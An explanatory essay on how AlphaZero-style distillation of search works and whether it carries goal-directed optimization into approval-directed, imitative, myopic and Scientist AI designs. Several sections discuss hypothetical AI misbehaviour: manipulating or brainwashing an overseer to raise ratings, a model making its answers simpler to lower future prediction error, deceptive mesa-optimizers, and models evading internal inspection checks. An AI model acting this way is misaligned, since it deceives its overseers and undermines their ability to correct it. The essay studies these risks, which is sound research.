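# Whether training networks to imitate search brings goal-directed optimization into non-agentic AI designs

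## How a network is trained to reproduce a search

Many AI systems learn by copying the results of a slower computation. Engineers run the slow procedure on many cases, record its answers, and train a neural network to produce the same answers in one step. The best-known examples come from board games. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by training a network on the results of its own look-ahead search. After training, the network can run with or without the slow procedure.

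Several proposals for safe AI try to avoid building a machine that pursues goals of its own. An approval-directed agent takes the action it predicts its overseer would rate highest; an imitative system outputs what a given person or process would output; myopic training scores each output by itself, so later results don't affect the training signal for that output. These designs still need good training targets, which can come from search or from amplification, which means calling a model many times, often with human help, to get a better answer than one call gives. The training data may therefore come from a goal-directed planner, but that doesn't settle whether a network trained on it becomes such a planner too. Board-game programs are the easiest place to see what the training does and does not pass on.

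*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026), an account of a current AlphaZero-style system trained on a single eight-GPU machine, gives the example of a chess position in which one move wins a pawn but allows a dangerous reply. A *search* generates candidate moves or plans, evaluates where they lead, and chooses by the evaluation. In this position, it would play out the capture on an internal board, reach the reply, and choose a safer move. A *policy* is a function from a situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. In systems like this one, the policy is a neural network that takes in the board and outputs a probability for every legal move in a single pass, without trying any replies. *Distillation* means training a network to reproduce the outputs of a slower or stronger process. If distillation works on this position, the policy network shifts probability from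 the pawn capture to the safer move, and the shift remains when the network runs without the search.

### The AlphaZero loop

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that began from random play and used no human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then applied a more general version, called AlphaZero, to three games. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), written for a wider audience, described a program that "becomes its own teacher". That description fits the program as a whole, but training changes only the network's weights and leaves the search code fixed.

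The network takes a position s and returns a vector p of move probabilities and a number v, which estimates how the game will end for the player to move. In AlphaZero, a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

These two outputs guide a *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), a search that grows a tree of possible futures and spends more visits on the branches that look better. For every move a in every position s of the tree, the program keeps the number of visits so far, N(s,a), the average value found beneath the move, Q(s,a), and the network's own probability for it, P(s,a), which goes by the name of the prior. One simulation starts at the current position and walks down the tree. At each step it follows the move with the highest score:

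Q(s,a) + U(s,a), where U(s,a) = c · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

The sum runs over all moves b available in s, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. Q is higher for moves that have turned out well so far. U is a bonus that is larger for moves the network rates highly and shrinks as the search tries a move more often. The search therefore follows the network's probabilities in early simulations and the values in later ones.

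When the walk reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. The program passes the resulting v back up the path, changing its sign at each move because the players alternate. It also adds one to each move's visit count and updates the move's average value. Older Go programs played fast random games to the end at this point, but AlphaGo Zero used only the network's estimate. Because the program knows the rules exactly, it can determine the position after any move without error, and only its evaluations of those positions can be wrong.

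After a fixed number of simulations (1,600 in AlphaGo Zero, 800 in AlphaZero's training) the visit counts at the root become a new set of move probabilities:

π(a|s) ∝ N(s,a)^(1/τ)

The temperature τ controls how sharply π concentrates on the most-visited move. At τ = 1, each move's probability is its share of the visits, and as τ approaches zero, the probability of the most-visited move approaches 1. Silver and colleagues set τ = 1 for the first 30 moves of each AlphaGo Zero game, to get varied positions, and close to zero afterwards. They also mixed random noise, with a weight of one quarter, into the priors at the root so that the search could try moves the network considered very unlikely.

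The program plays a move drawn from π, searches again in the next position, and goes on until the game ends with a result z. Each position then yields one training example: the board s, the search probabilities π, and the result z from the point of view of the player to move. Gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights θ in small steps, lowers this loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a|s) log p(a|s) + k‖θ‖²

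The first term is the squared error of the value estimate. The second is the *cross-entropy* between the search's probabilities and the network's, and minimizing it distils the search into the network. The last term, with a small constant k, keeps the weights from growing large. The program then plays more games with the new weights, and each search starts from better priors and evaluations.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first training run, which took about three days. A new network took over generating the games only if it won more than 55 per cent of a 400-game match against the old one. Silver and colleagues dropped that test in AlphaZero and updated one network continually, over 44 million games for chess.

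### One position in numbers

This example uses invented figures but the method's actual arithmetic. Move A is the pawn capture, move B is the safer alternative, and move C is a third legal move. The search makes 800 visits, and τ = 1.

| Move | Network's probability | Visits | Target | Target minus probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 80 | 0.10 | −0.50 |
| B | 0.30 | 680 | 0.85 | +0.55 |
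| C | 0.10 | 40 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

With natural logarithms, the cross-entropy of the network's probabilities against the target is −(0.10 log 0.60 + 0.85 log 0.30 + 0.05 log 0.10), or about 1.19. Nearly all of it (1.02) comes from move B, which received most of the search's visits but a probability of only 0.30 from the network. Because the target is spread over three moves, the loss cannot fall below about 0.52, which the network reaches when its probabilities equal the target. Training closes the gap of 0.67 between 1.19 and this minimum.

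The last column gives the direction of the first gradient descent step. A network of this kind computes a raw score for each move and converts the scores into probabilities. Gradient descent changes each score in proportion to the target minus the network's probability for that move, so B's score rises, A's falls by nearly as much, and C's hardly changes.

A lower temperature would sharpen the lesson. At τ = 0.5 the same visits give B a target of about 0.98.

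In practice, a network trains on many positions rather than on one until the gap is gone. Braun's system allows four training presentations for each new position and draws them from a store that grows to 20 million positions. The same weights have to work for all of them, so the network must mostly learn regularities that hold across many positions, such as what a dangerous reply tends to look like. This is why the trained network gives sensible probabilities in positions that no search ever examined, and why nobody can tell from the loss which regularities it has learned.

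### Expert iteration and policy improvement

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, arrived at the same loop independently and gave it a general form, *expert iteration*. It has two players. The apprentice is a fast policy, usually a neural network. The expert is a slow procedure, usually a tree search, that calls on the apprentice for guidance. Each round has four steps:

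1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The expert searches each position and returns a target.
3. A new apprentice trains on those targets.
4. The new apprentice goes into the expert, which becomes stronger for the next round.

Without the fourth step, this is ordinary imitation of a fixed teacher. Guo and colleagues did that in 2014, when they trained a network to imitate the moves an MCTS chose in Atari games. The fourth step makes the teacher change during training. How fast the apprentice can improve depends on how much better the expert is and how much of that advantage the next apprentice learns.

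Anthony and colleagues tested the scheme on Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, using a nine-by-nine board. A search guided by a trained apprentice won 97 per cent of games against the same search without a network. The network made the search half as fast, but doubling the simulations of the plain search raised its win rate to only 56 per cent, so the gain was far larger than extra computing time could explain. Over a longer run, later apprentices comfortably beat the experts of earlier rounds, because the network had by then learned more than any single search in its early training data contained.

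Silver and colleagues describe MCTS in this setting as a "policy improvement operator". The phrase comes from policy iteration, which alternates between estimating how good a policy is and using that estimate to construct a better one. MCTS takes the network's probabilities p and returns probabilities π that usually lead to much stronger moves. Distillation then projects π back into the space of functions the network can represent, and the cycle repeats.

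What does the operator optimize? Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked this out. They showed that the visit shares approximate the solution of an explicit optimization problem: out of all probability distributions y over the moves, find the one that maximizes

Σ Q(s,a) · y(a) − λ · KL(P, y)

The first part is the expected value of a move drawn from y, according to the search's own estimates. The second is a penalty for departing from the network's prior P, where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The weight λ is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of simulations, N, so a longer search depends less on the prior and more on the estimated values. If the solution doesn't change during the search, each move's share of visits differs from it by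 at most (m − 1)/(m + N), where m is the number of moves. For three moves and 800 simulations, that is about 0.0025.

*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) points out that the solution is essentially the distribution at which every move has the same score Q + U. The differences in value Q between moves in the invented position can therefore be calculated from their bonuses U. With c = 1.5, the value in Braun's system, the bonuses at the end of the search are about 0.31 for A, 0.02 for B and 0.10 for C. For the scores to be equal, the value of B must be about 0.30 higher than that of A but only 0.08 higher than that of C. Move C is nearly as good as B, but its target is only 0.05 because the network initially gave it little probability. The target thus blends the search's values with the network's earlier probabilities, and a good move that the network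 underrates may need several rounds to reach a high probability.

The Q values estimate the game's result, so each target reflects the search's objective, which is to win. The network can copy these targets without containing any statement of that objective.

The improvement holds on average, but not necessarily in every position. With few simulations, the visit counts are coarse and some moves get no visits. Grill and colleagues found that a variant of the algorithm using the exact solution reliably outperformed the original, with the clearest gains at small budgets. Larger budgets also leave errors. In Braun's chess system, a 600-visit search agreed with the same network's 10,000-visit search on the best move in only 72.4 per cent of positions.

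Braun also reports a failed experiment in which a controller assigned short searches to positions where it predicted that a longer one would change little. On average, the resulting targets were closer to those of a deep search than if the same effort had been split evenly, but the networks trained on them were some 60 to 100 Elo points weaker (Elo is the usual rating scale for chess players). Braun's tentative explanation is that targets close to the network's existing probabilities teach it little, however accurate they are. If that is right, the useful part of a distilled search is its corrections to those probabilities. This is one engineer's result on one system, but it fits the arithmetic above, where the size of the push on each move is the difference between target and probability.

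### Outputs and recorded steps

The search covers hundreds of positions, but the network's policy training receives only one number per move. Those numbers don't record the order in which the search tried the moves, the reply that refuted the capture, or the point at which the visits shifted to B. Anthony and colleagues remark that a vector well under a kilobyte can summarize each of their searches, which ran to 10,000 simulations.

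Engineers have some choice about which search output to keep, and Anthony and colleagues compared two options. A *chosen-action target* records only the move a* that the search selected, and the loss is −log p(a*). In the invented position this is −log 0.30, about 1.20, and training would push B's probability toward 1. A *tree-policy target* records the whole distribution of visits, as in AlphaZero. Networks trained on 100,000 positions with each kind of target predicted the search's move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0 and 47.7 per cent, but the network trained on the full distribution played 50 Elo points better, give or take 13. This is probably because a distribution distinguishes a near-tie from a blunder, so the network can concentrate its accuracy where a mistake would be serious.

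Both are still outputs of the search. Training on its *recorded steps* would instead use examples that list the lines the search examined, the value it found for each, and the places where it backtracked. A network that learns to write out such a record one step at a time is trained on the procedure itself, and may carry out a search step by step in its output when it runs. Training on the search's outputs doesn't teach a particular procedure, because any internal computation that yields the right probabilities gets the same loss, whether it is a large store of patterns, a compact look-ahead, or some mixture.

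However, the same network that outputs move probabilities must also estimate a position's value by predicting z, and the two tasks share most of its layers. Braun's system adds two training tasks, predicting the search's probabilities at the next move and the remaining length of the game. All of these targets are facts about the future, so the training favours internal features that carry information about what comes next, even though none of the targets is a step of the search. But forecasting how a position will turn out is not enough for search, which also requires comparing the forecasts for several moves and choosing among them.

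### Names for what may form inside

*Consequentialist cognition* is computation that selects actions by modelling their consequences and judging those consequences against an objective. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) with the rules of chess is a clear example because programmers wrote every part of it. It is an open question whether the network trained on the search's outputs contains similar computation.

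The usual vocabulary for that possibility comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Gradient descent is the base optimizer, and the criterion it optimizes is the base objective. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, it is called a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" as the opposite of "meta"), and the objective it searches by is the mesa-objective.

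The definition depends on a system's internal structure. People design bottle caps to keep water in the bottle, but a bottle cap runs no optimization. Hubinger and colleagues say such a system can still have a *behavioural objective*, the objective an observer would infer from perfect knowledge of what the system does. A chess network that wins its games may have winning as its behavioural objective whether or not it runs an optimization internally.

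AlphaZero's training uses two optimizers, apart from any that might arise inside the network. Gradient descent searches over weights, and MCTS searches over moves. MCTS is not a mesa-optimizer, because people wrote it. The base objective is the loss l, which rewards the policy for agreeing with the search. Winning affects the policy's target only indirectly, through the values that shaped the visit counts. If the network learned to search internally for winning moves, its mesa-objective would already differ from the criterion used to train its move probabilities, though nobody would notice in ordinary positions.

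Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay by the researcher Beren Millidge, distinguishes two ways of getting good answers. In *direct optimization*, a system computes the best response to each new case on the spot. MCTS is the standard example. In *amortized optimization*, a system uses solved examples to learn a mapping from cases to solutions, then applies that mapping to new cases. The name comes from spreading a cost over many uses. Collecting the examples and training on them takes a lot of work, but each later use takes little, so with enough uses the system saves more work than the preparation took. The full AlphaZero program is a hybrid, a direct optimizer that uses amortized estimates. The network without the search is amortized.

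Millidge expects direct and amortized optimizers to respond differently to more computation. A direct optimizer with more computing time can search deeper and arrive at behaviour unlike anything it did before. An amortized system's behaviour in new situations depends on how its learned mapping generalizes, and more computation only brings that mapping closer to the pattern in its data. This seems right for a fixed set of examples, but in expert iteration the data keep changing, because every improvement in the mapping strengthens the search that produces the next examples. The limit Millidge describes therefore applies to each round of distillation, but much less clearly to the whole loop.

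In these terms, the worry about mesa-optimizers is that training an amortized system might produce a direct optimizer inside the learned mapping, because some problems are best solved by working through each case afresh. Millidge thinks a powerful direct optimizer would be hard to fit into a single pass of current architectures, because a pass has a fixed number of layers and no provision for the branching and repetition of a tree search, but he is "pretty uncertain". The obstacle is weaker for systems that run many passes and can carry information from one to the next, as language models do when they write.

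*Learned look-ahead* falls between a store of patterns and a full internal search. A network that has it internally represents future steps and uses them, but need not compare several futures. For example, it might represent the move it is likely to play two turns from now and use that to choose its current move, without considering any alternative. Such a network would not meet the definition of a mesa-optimizer, but it would do more than recognize patterns in the current board.

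For any network trained on a search, this leaves three questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

To test whether the network's outputs serve the search's objective in familiar situations, researchers can remove the search and check whether the network still picks good moves in positions like those it trained on.

To show that a network computes the consequences of moves internally, researchers have to find representations of future steps inside it and check that its choice of move depends on them. Good moves are not enough evidence, because a table of patterns may choose the same move as a planner.

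Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. If it is then placed among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may go to the doors, go to the red objects, or do nothing competent. They expect a mesa-optimizer to keep pursuing its own objective when its surroundings change, because it computes its actions from that objective. However, they call the link between internal search and coherent goals an assumption that needs more work.

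## Where distilled search enters approval-directed, imitative and myopic designs

In AlphaZero, a search that programmers wrote works out the consequences of possible moves. Approval-directed, imitative and myopic designs instead rely on a person, or a larger process built around a person, to think through consequences, and the network trains only on the conclusion.

### Approval in place of outcomes

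Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed approval-directed agents in the 2010s in the essay *Approval directed agents*. Its characters are a human overseer, Hugh, and an AI system, Arthur. For every action open to it, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give that action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. With a for an action and E for an expected value, the contrast with a goal-directed agent is:

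Approval-directed: choose the a that maximizes E[Hugh's rating of a]

Goal-directed: choose the a that maximizes E[value of the outcome, given a]

Both agents choose the option with the highest score, but they score different things. Unlike the goal-directed agent, Arthur would not take an action that would work very well if Hugh would forbid it after thinking it over.

Arthur can still act with foresight, because Hugh has some and Christiano advises him to rate one action above another if he expects it to have better consequences. But this design limits Arthur's ability, because Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them. At chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh believes to be good, including some that are bad.

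The ratings also have to reflect how much is at stake. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and Arthur drives. But if Hugh would rate a safe detour at, say, 0.995 whether or not the bridge holds, Arthur takes the detour. Hugh's ratings of individual actions therefore have to play much of the role that values play in a goal-directed agent.

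Christiano expects this design to be safer largely because its failures should be mundane. If Hugh is apathetic and rates carelessly, Arthur becomes careless too, and somebody notices. A goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake, because correction would interfere with that goal. An approval-directed agent also commits to little in advance. If a question comes up about its own design or about who should oversee it, it does whatever the overseer would approve of at that point.

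Christiano uses an example to show why Arthur would not tamper with the ratings. Action X causes Hugh to raise all his ratings by 0.2, and Hugh always rates action Y 0.1 above X. Suppose Hugh normally rates X 0.5 and Y 0.6, so after the tampering he would rate them 0.7 and 0.8. A system that maximizes the rating it actually receives chooses X, because taking X earns 0.7 and taking Y earns only 0.6. Arthur compares both actions under the same set of ratings, and Y is rated higher in either set. This protection depends on Hugh being willing to rate actions that Arthur did not take.

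A recent post, *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), credits the researcher Abram Demski with a general version of this point. If an agent wants a human to evaluate it well later, one way to achieve that is to deceive or brainwash the human. If the agent instead evaluates its plans by the human's present judgement, a plan to brainwash the human scores badly, because the human has not yet been brainwashed. The post compares this to pride. Someone who greatly admires an honest person, and imagines that person's reaction while making plans, will dislike the idea of winning their praise by a trick, even one that would work.

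However, the post describes two obstacles and does not claim to have overcome either. One is that an overseer who doesn't understand a technical idea can't rate plans that use it, which limits what the system can invent. The other is that no human could inspect the billions or trillions of plans that a capable system might consider, so the system needs a learned stand-in for the overseer, and the stand-in will sometimes be wrong. In *Possibility of act-based agents*, on a personal wiki, IssaRice lists among other doubts that an approval maximizer still takes the action with the top score, and so may have the same problems as any other maximizer. The need for a stand-in strengthens this doubt, because a thorough search for the action that the stand-in rates highest may well turn up the stand-in's mistakes.

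*Approval directed agents* also raises a worry that applies to distilled search. To predict Hugh's ratings, Arthur has to think, and it might choose its thoughts in a goal-directed way, running a calculation because that will help it predict. Arthur would then be pursuing goals internally even though its outward actions were directed by approval. Christiano proposes applying the same rule one level down, to Arthur's thinking, so that Arthur runs the calculation because Hugh would rate running it highly. The regress ends in simple instructions and heuristics, which the system follows without reasoning about anyone's approval.

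This works only if someone can choose how the internal steps work, but in a network trained end to end, gradient descent determines that. Christiano at first thought that a black-box search over possible agents probably could not produce approval-directed ones. He later withdrew that conclusion in a note to the essay and made it a priority either to handle this setting or to identify the exact obstruction.

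### From AlphaGo Zero to amplification

Christiano proposes to get around the overseer's limits by giving the overseer more time, more computers and assistants as the agent improves. The assistants can be calls to the current version of the agent. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), he explained the resulting training loop by comparing it with the Go program. The general scheme is called *iterated distillation and amplification*, or IDA.

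| Role | AlphaGo Zero | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Fast policy | Move probabilities p, with the value estimate v | A model A that predicts what the whole system will eventually decide |
| Slow process | Monte Carlo tree search with 1,600 simulations | Many calls to A, for instance to split up a question or to think longer |
| Distillation | p learns the search's choices | A learns the amplified decisions |
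| Next round | A better p makes the search stronger | A better A makes the amplified process stronger |

To decide whether a town should build a second school, a person might ask the model how many children will live there in ten years, how many places the present school has, and what a new building would cost, then combine the replies. Training teaches the model to give the combined answer in one call. In the next round, each of the person's three calls does the work of a person with three calls, so the new target draws on nine calls to the original model. After five rounds the number would be 3⁵, or 243, if each round of training copied its target perfectly, which no real training does.

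Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, and nobody knows how to write one that faithfully captures what people want. Christiano's main point is that AlphaGo Zero's loop instead gets its objective from a slow process that improves a policy. Training moves toward a *fixed point*, a policy that this process would leave unchanged. If researchers could find an improvement step that makes a policy more capable while keeping it aligned (roughly, still trying to do what people want), they could repeat the step many times.

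He does not think MCTS would be suitable if it pursued a simple goal in the real world. When a commenter asked why, another replied that MCTS maximizes whatever computable function it is given, and that strong optimization of an imperfect function leads to bad results. A search selects the branches with the highest scores, including those whose scores are mistakenly high. In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so the goal contains no such mistakes. A simple goal in the real world would leave out most of what people care about, and a deeper search would find more ways to exploit the omissions.

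"Think longer" might do better because it extends the policy's own judgement instead of maximizing a separate target. Christiano suggests that if the policy already "wants" to be aligned in some sense, more thinking may make it both smarter and more aligned. But a person who thinks longer about a hard decision will usually search too, by imagining several plans and comparing where they lead. Distilled deliberation may therefore contain as much foresight as distilled tree search. The person can also stop and question the standard of comparison, whereas the rules of Go are fixed for MCTS.

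Christiano describes AlphaGo Zero's slow process as MCTS plus a rollout, which is a fast game played to the end. A reader has since published a correction noting that AlphaGo Zero's search did not use rollouts. The analogy still holds, because the self-play games are played to a result and that result trains the value estimate.

Comments on the essay raised another reason the results matter. Every game of Go has a winner, even if both sides play badly, so the program regularly gets information that doesn't depend on its own evaluations. A model that answers questions with the help of earlier versions of itself has no equivalent outside check. One reply accepted that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable than amplification in general, and gave this as part of the motivation for the later experiments with amplification.

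### Whether distillation is the weak step

Another commenter on the same essay argued that even if amplification preserves alignment, the next step, distillation, trains a new network by ordinary supervised learning, which is not safe in general. The commenter considered safe distillation the hardest challenge of the approach. The AlphaZero loss supports this concern because it depends only on the network's outputs on its training cases.

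A reply pointed to Christiano's work on worst-case performance, which includes adversarial training (searching for inputs that make the model fail), formal verification and tools for inspecting a network's internals. The commenter doubted that a method restricted in this way could keep up with unrestricted training. They guessed there was only a 5 per cent chance that an aligned system of this type would take at most twice as long to build as an unrestricted one, and a 30 per cent chance that it would take at most ten times as long.

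AlexMennen (2018) offers a more hopeful view of imperfect copying in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*. The post distinguishes alignment from capability in a Go program. The program is aligned if its behaviour is best described as trying to win, and capable if it is good at steering the game toward whatever it is trying for. A program that combined a strong tree search with arbitrary ratings of positions would be capable but badly aligned, because it would skilfully reach positions that have nothing to do with winning.

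Something like this can happen inside AlphaGo Zero. If the network overrates a bad position, the search favors moves that lead to it. But the positions that follow turn out worse than predicted, which lowers the value estimate. AlexMennen concludes that the search stage raises both alignment and capability, while retraining the policy lowers both a little because the policy only approximates the search. The loop works because the gains exceed the losses. On this view, the distillation step in IDA can lose some alignment as long as the next amplification step corrects any problems that result.

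That condition is much easier to meet in Go, where the program plays millions of games and a wrong estimate of a position leads to surprising results. In amplification, a person corrects the model's errors with help from calls to the same model. If the model makes the same mistake in every call, the person may never see a conflict. If the mistake appears only in situations outside the training data, there may be no later round to correct it.

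### Imitation, approval and the checks on them

Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) develops two versions of the scheme and adds safeguards for the distillation step. Both versions use an operator, Amp(M), which stands for a human answering a question with access to a model M. In *imitative amplification*, M is trained to give the answer Amp(M) would give. In *approval-based amplification*, M proposes an answer, Amp(M) evaluates it, and M is trained to maximize that evaluation.

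In the limit of unlimited data, model size and training time, the imitative version approaches an imaginary tree of people, each of whom can pass questions to people below them. Christiano named this tree HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Proponents expect an imitator of HCH to have no aims of its own because every judgement in the tree is a human one, and the people in it can follow agreed rules. Those people could still follow a bad policy, by accident or on purpose. The argument also applies only in that limit, and a real network may match HCH on its training questions while computing its answers in a very different way.

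The limit of the approval-based version is harder to analyse because each person in the tree consults a model trained to win someone's approval. Such a model might offer ideas that no human would have had, since people often recognize a good idea more easily than they produce one. For the same reason, it might learn to produce convincing but wrong arguments. Hubinger notes that people could recover the human tree by first deciding what they would have answered, then scoring the model's answer by its distance from their own. This would remove the model's incentive to impress them, but also their chance of learning anything they would not have thought of.

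Hubinger considers two safeguards for the imitative version. Under *intermittent oversight*, training pauses whenever the model to be imitated changes, and Amp(M) checks M for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour using attacks and tools for reading its internals. Under *relaxed adversarial training*, the check is part of the training signal, so M learns both to imitate Amp(M) and to lower the probability of catastrophe that Amp(M) assigns to it. Hubinger pairs the approval-based version with this continuous check. The check could steer a model away from deception before any appears, but it also trains the model to pass inspection, which the model might do by becoming harder to read.

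The overseer has a built-in advantage because it is a human plus a model at least as strong as any that M has trained to imitate. This advantage may not last, because M has to compress what the slow process does to be worth using, and a good compression could make M stronger than its targets. Hubinger assesses this by argument and reports no experiments.

Because deception is hard to detect directly, Hubinger suggests checking for myopia, a simpler property of how a model thinks that would rule out deception. A myopic model determines its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, and a non-myopic one by the output's consequences. Myopic training concerns only the training signal, so it does not guarantee a model that is myopic in Hubinger's sense.

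In an imitative design, M trains to predict a human who reads M's own answers. If M aimed to reduce its future prediction errors, it could give simple, less useful answers, because a person who relied on them would be easier to predict. Myopic training never rewards this strategy, but a model that had somehow come to aim for low error in general would have a reason to adopt it. A check on the model's internals would have to detect that aim. Hubinger adds that approval is a single-step signal, fully compatible with a myopic model, and that successfully checking the approval-based version for myopia could yield approval-directed agents.

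### How foresight gets into a myopic system

Suppose action A yields 5 now and nothing later, while action B yields 0 now and 12 later. An overseer who looks ahead rates A at 5 and B at 12. A system that maximizes only the immediate rating then picks B and gives up the 5, even though it values nothing that happens after the rating.

A third action, C, shows what the restriction is for. It is small talk that accomplishes nothing, so the overseer rates it at 0, but it would leave her in a mood to overrate later actions by a total of 20 points. The table omits the ratings common to all three choices.

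| What the system maximizes | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff now | 5 | 0 | 0 | A |
| The overseer's rating of this action | 5 | 12 | 0 | B |
| This rating plus all later ones | 5 | 12 | 20 | C |

Proponents of myopic approval want the middle row because it keeps the useful plan, whose benefits come later, and gives the system no reason to manipulate the overseer. The foresight comes from whoever computed the 12. If she computed it by imagining where each action leads and comparing the results, she ran a search, and a network that learns to predict her ratings has distilled that search.

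AlphaZero's policy training has the same form. This is an inference from the loss function; Silver and colleagues do not describe the training this way. The policy term scores each position separately, without counting later errors or results, so the policy loss is myopic. Yet the trained policy makes quiet moves that help win the game fifty moves later.

By contrast, the original AlphaGo refined its policy with policy-gradient reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, this method changes the weights in proportion to z · ∇log p(a|s), where z is the final result, a is the move played in position s, and ∇log p(a|s) gives the direction in weight space that makes the move more likely. After a win, every move the winner made becomes more probable, including those from the opening. Myopic training excludes this direct effect of a distant result on an earlier output.

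In AlphaZero, the result of a game affects the policy indirectly, through the value estimates used in search. Suppose the program plays a move and loses. The loss does not directly make the move less likely, and training may even make it more likely if the search favoured it. But the loss lowers the value estimates for the positions along the way. When a later search reaches similar positions, it finds lower values and gives the move fewer visits. This lowers the policy target for the move, and training on that target then lowers the move's probability. The training loop as a whole therefore learns from game results, even though each policy update is based on a single position.

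The value output limits the comparison because it is trained on the final result. Its loss scores only the prediction of that result and does not reward the move, but the value and policy outputs share layers, so the policy can also use features that help predict the result.

The inference covers the training signal and the resulting play, but not how the network computes its probabilities. A network that chose its moves by representing a future win would not be myopic in Hubinger's sense, even though its policy training was myopic throughout.

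### Scientist AI

The imitative design relies on human judgement at every point in the tree. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) see imitating people as a source of danger, because a system that copies what people write may also copy what drives them, including self-preservation and a readiness to deceive. They propose a *Scientist AI* that explains and predicts but does not act. They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the means to affect the world, and goal-directedness. Their design keeps the intelligence, limits the system's means of affecting the world to stating probabilities, and aims to remove goal-directedness.

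The system has two parts. A *world model* proposes causal theories T to explain the data D, and gives more weight to theories that are short and fit the data well. An *inference machine* then answers questions by averaging over the theories. In simplified form, the probability of an answer Y to a question X is:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) · P(T | D)

The sum runs over all theories, which are far too many to compute, so a neural network learns to approximate the result. This is amortized optimization applied to probabilities. Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to Go, whose rules fit on a page but which takes a large network to play well. They also propose extra deliberation when answering, similar to AlphaGo's tree search.

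The inference machine learns from averaging over theories, which, unlike MCTS, does not favour any outcome, such as a win. However, some questions are about agents, and the right answer to "what will this chess champion play?" depends on which moves are good. Discussing a different proposal, Hubinger suspected that any model able to answer questions about an agent's best action would have to run some sort of optimization. If so, a non-agentic predictor could contain search that it uses to make predictions, and its safety would depend on that search being used only for that.

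Bengio and colleagues consider the worry that agency might emerge anyway, and give several reasons to expect that it would not. Training changes only the network's parameters, on a fixed objective with no feedback from the outside world, so nothing rewards the system for influencing events. Each question has one correct probability, so the system cannot choose an answer for its effects. This does not hold for contradictory questions, which the system should refuse. The system keeps no memory between questions. Users can also ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer, which removes self-fulfilling predictions.

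Their last reason is simplicity. A theory's prior weight halves with each extra bit needed to state it, so ten bits of hidden "agentic instructions" would make it 1,024 times less probable. A network with limited capacity would also lose accuracy elsewhere if it used some of that capacity for secret plans. Both points count against goals that don't improve prediction, but they count much less against an internal search that improves predictions about people or games, because the added accuracy would make up for the extra bits and capacity. The paper says more research is needed on this threat.

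It also warns that a user could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal and then carrying out the answers. The code around a network can thus supply a goal that the network lacks, and this could also happen in amplification, which calls a model many times. *AI Safety* (2026) accordingly treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system. If an AI agent proposes to install a software patch, for example, the predictor estimates the likely consequences, while independent verification and operational controls remain in place.

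Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn parts of the case into a theorem. To keep the system from imitating its sources, they would label an ordinary text as "this author claimed X" and have the system estimate separately whether X is true. They also formalize the isolation of training as *consequence-invariance*, which requires that training never select a predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. AlphaZero does not meet this requirement, even though its policy loss is myopic, because its own play produces the positions and results it later trains on. Scoring outputs one at a time and keeping them from influencing later training are therefore separate precautions.

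The theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, which means one that would cause a specified harm with more than a permitted probability, even behind a filter that blocks answers it predicts to be harmful:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The paper groups possible predictors by their training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If, hypothetically, R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The paper does not measure R or C for a real system. It argues that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, all understating the danger. C should stay small because consequence-invariant training has no signal that points toward such errors.

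The argument depends mostly on the size of C. Randomly initialized networks that play strong chess are also vanishingly rare, but training finds one because reducing the loss leads to it. Among predictors with equal loss, the loss can't lead training to the dangerous ones in this way. Training might still favour some kinds of network over others that are just as accurate, and those could include the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such accidental correlations are possible, and that the estimate of R could fail if harmful errors happen to add little to the training loss.

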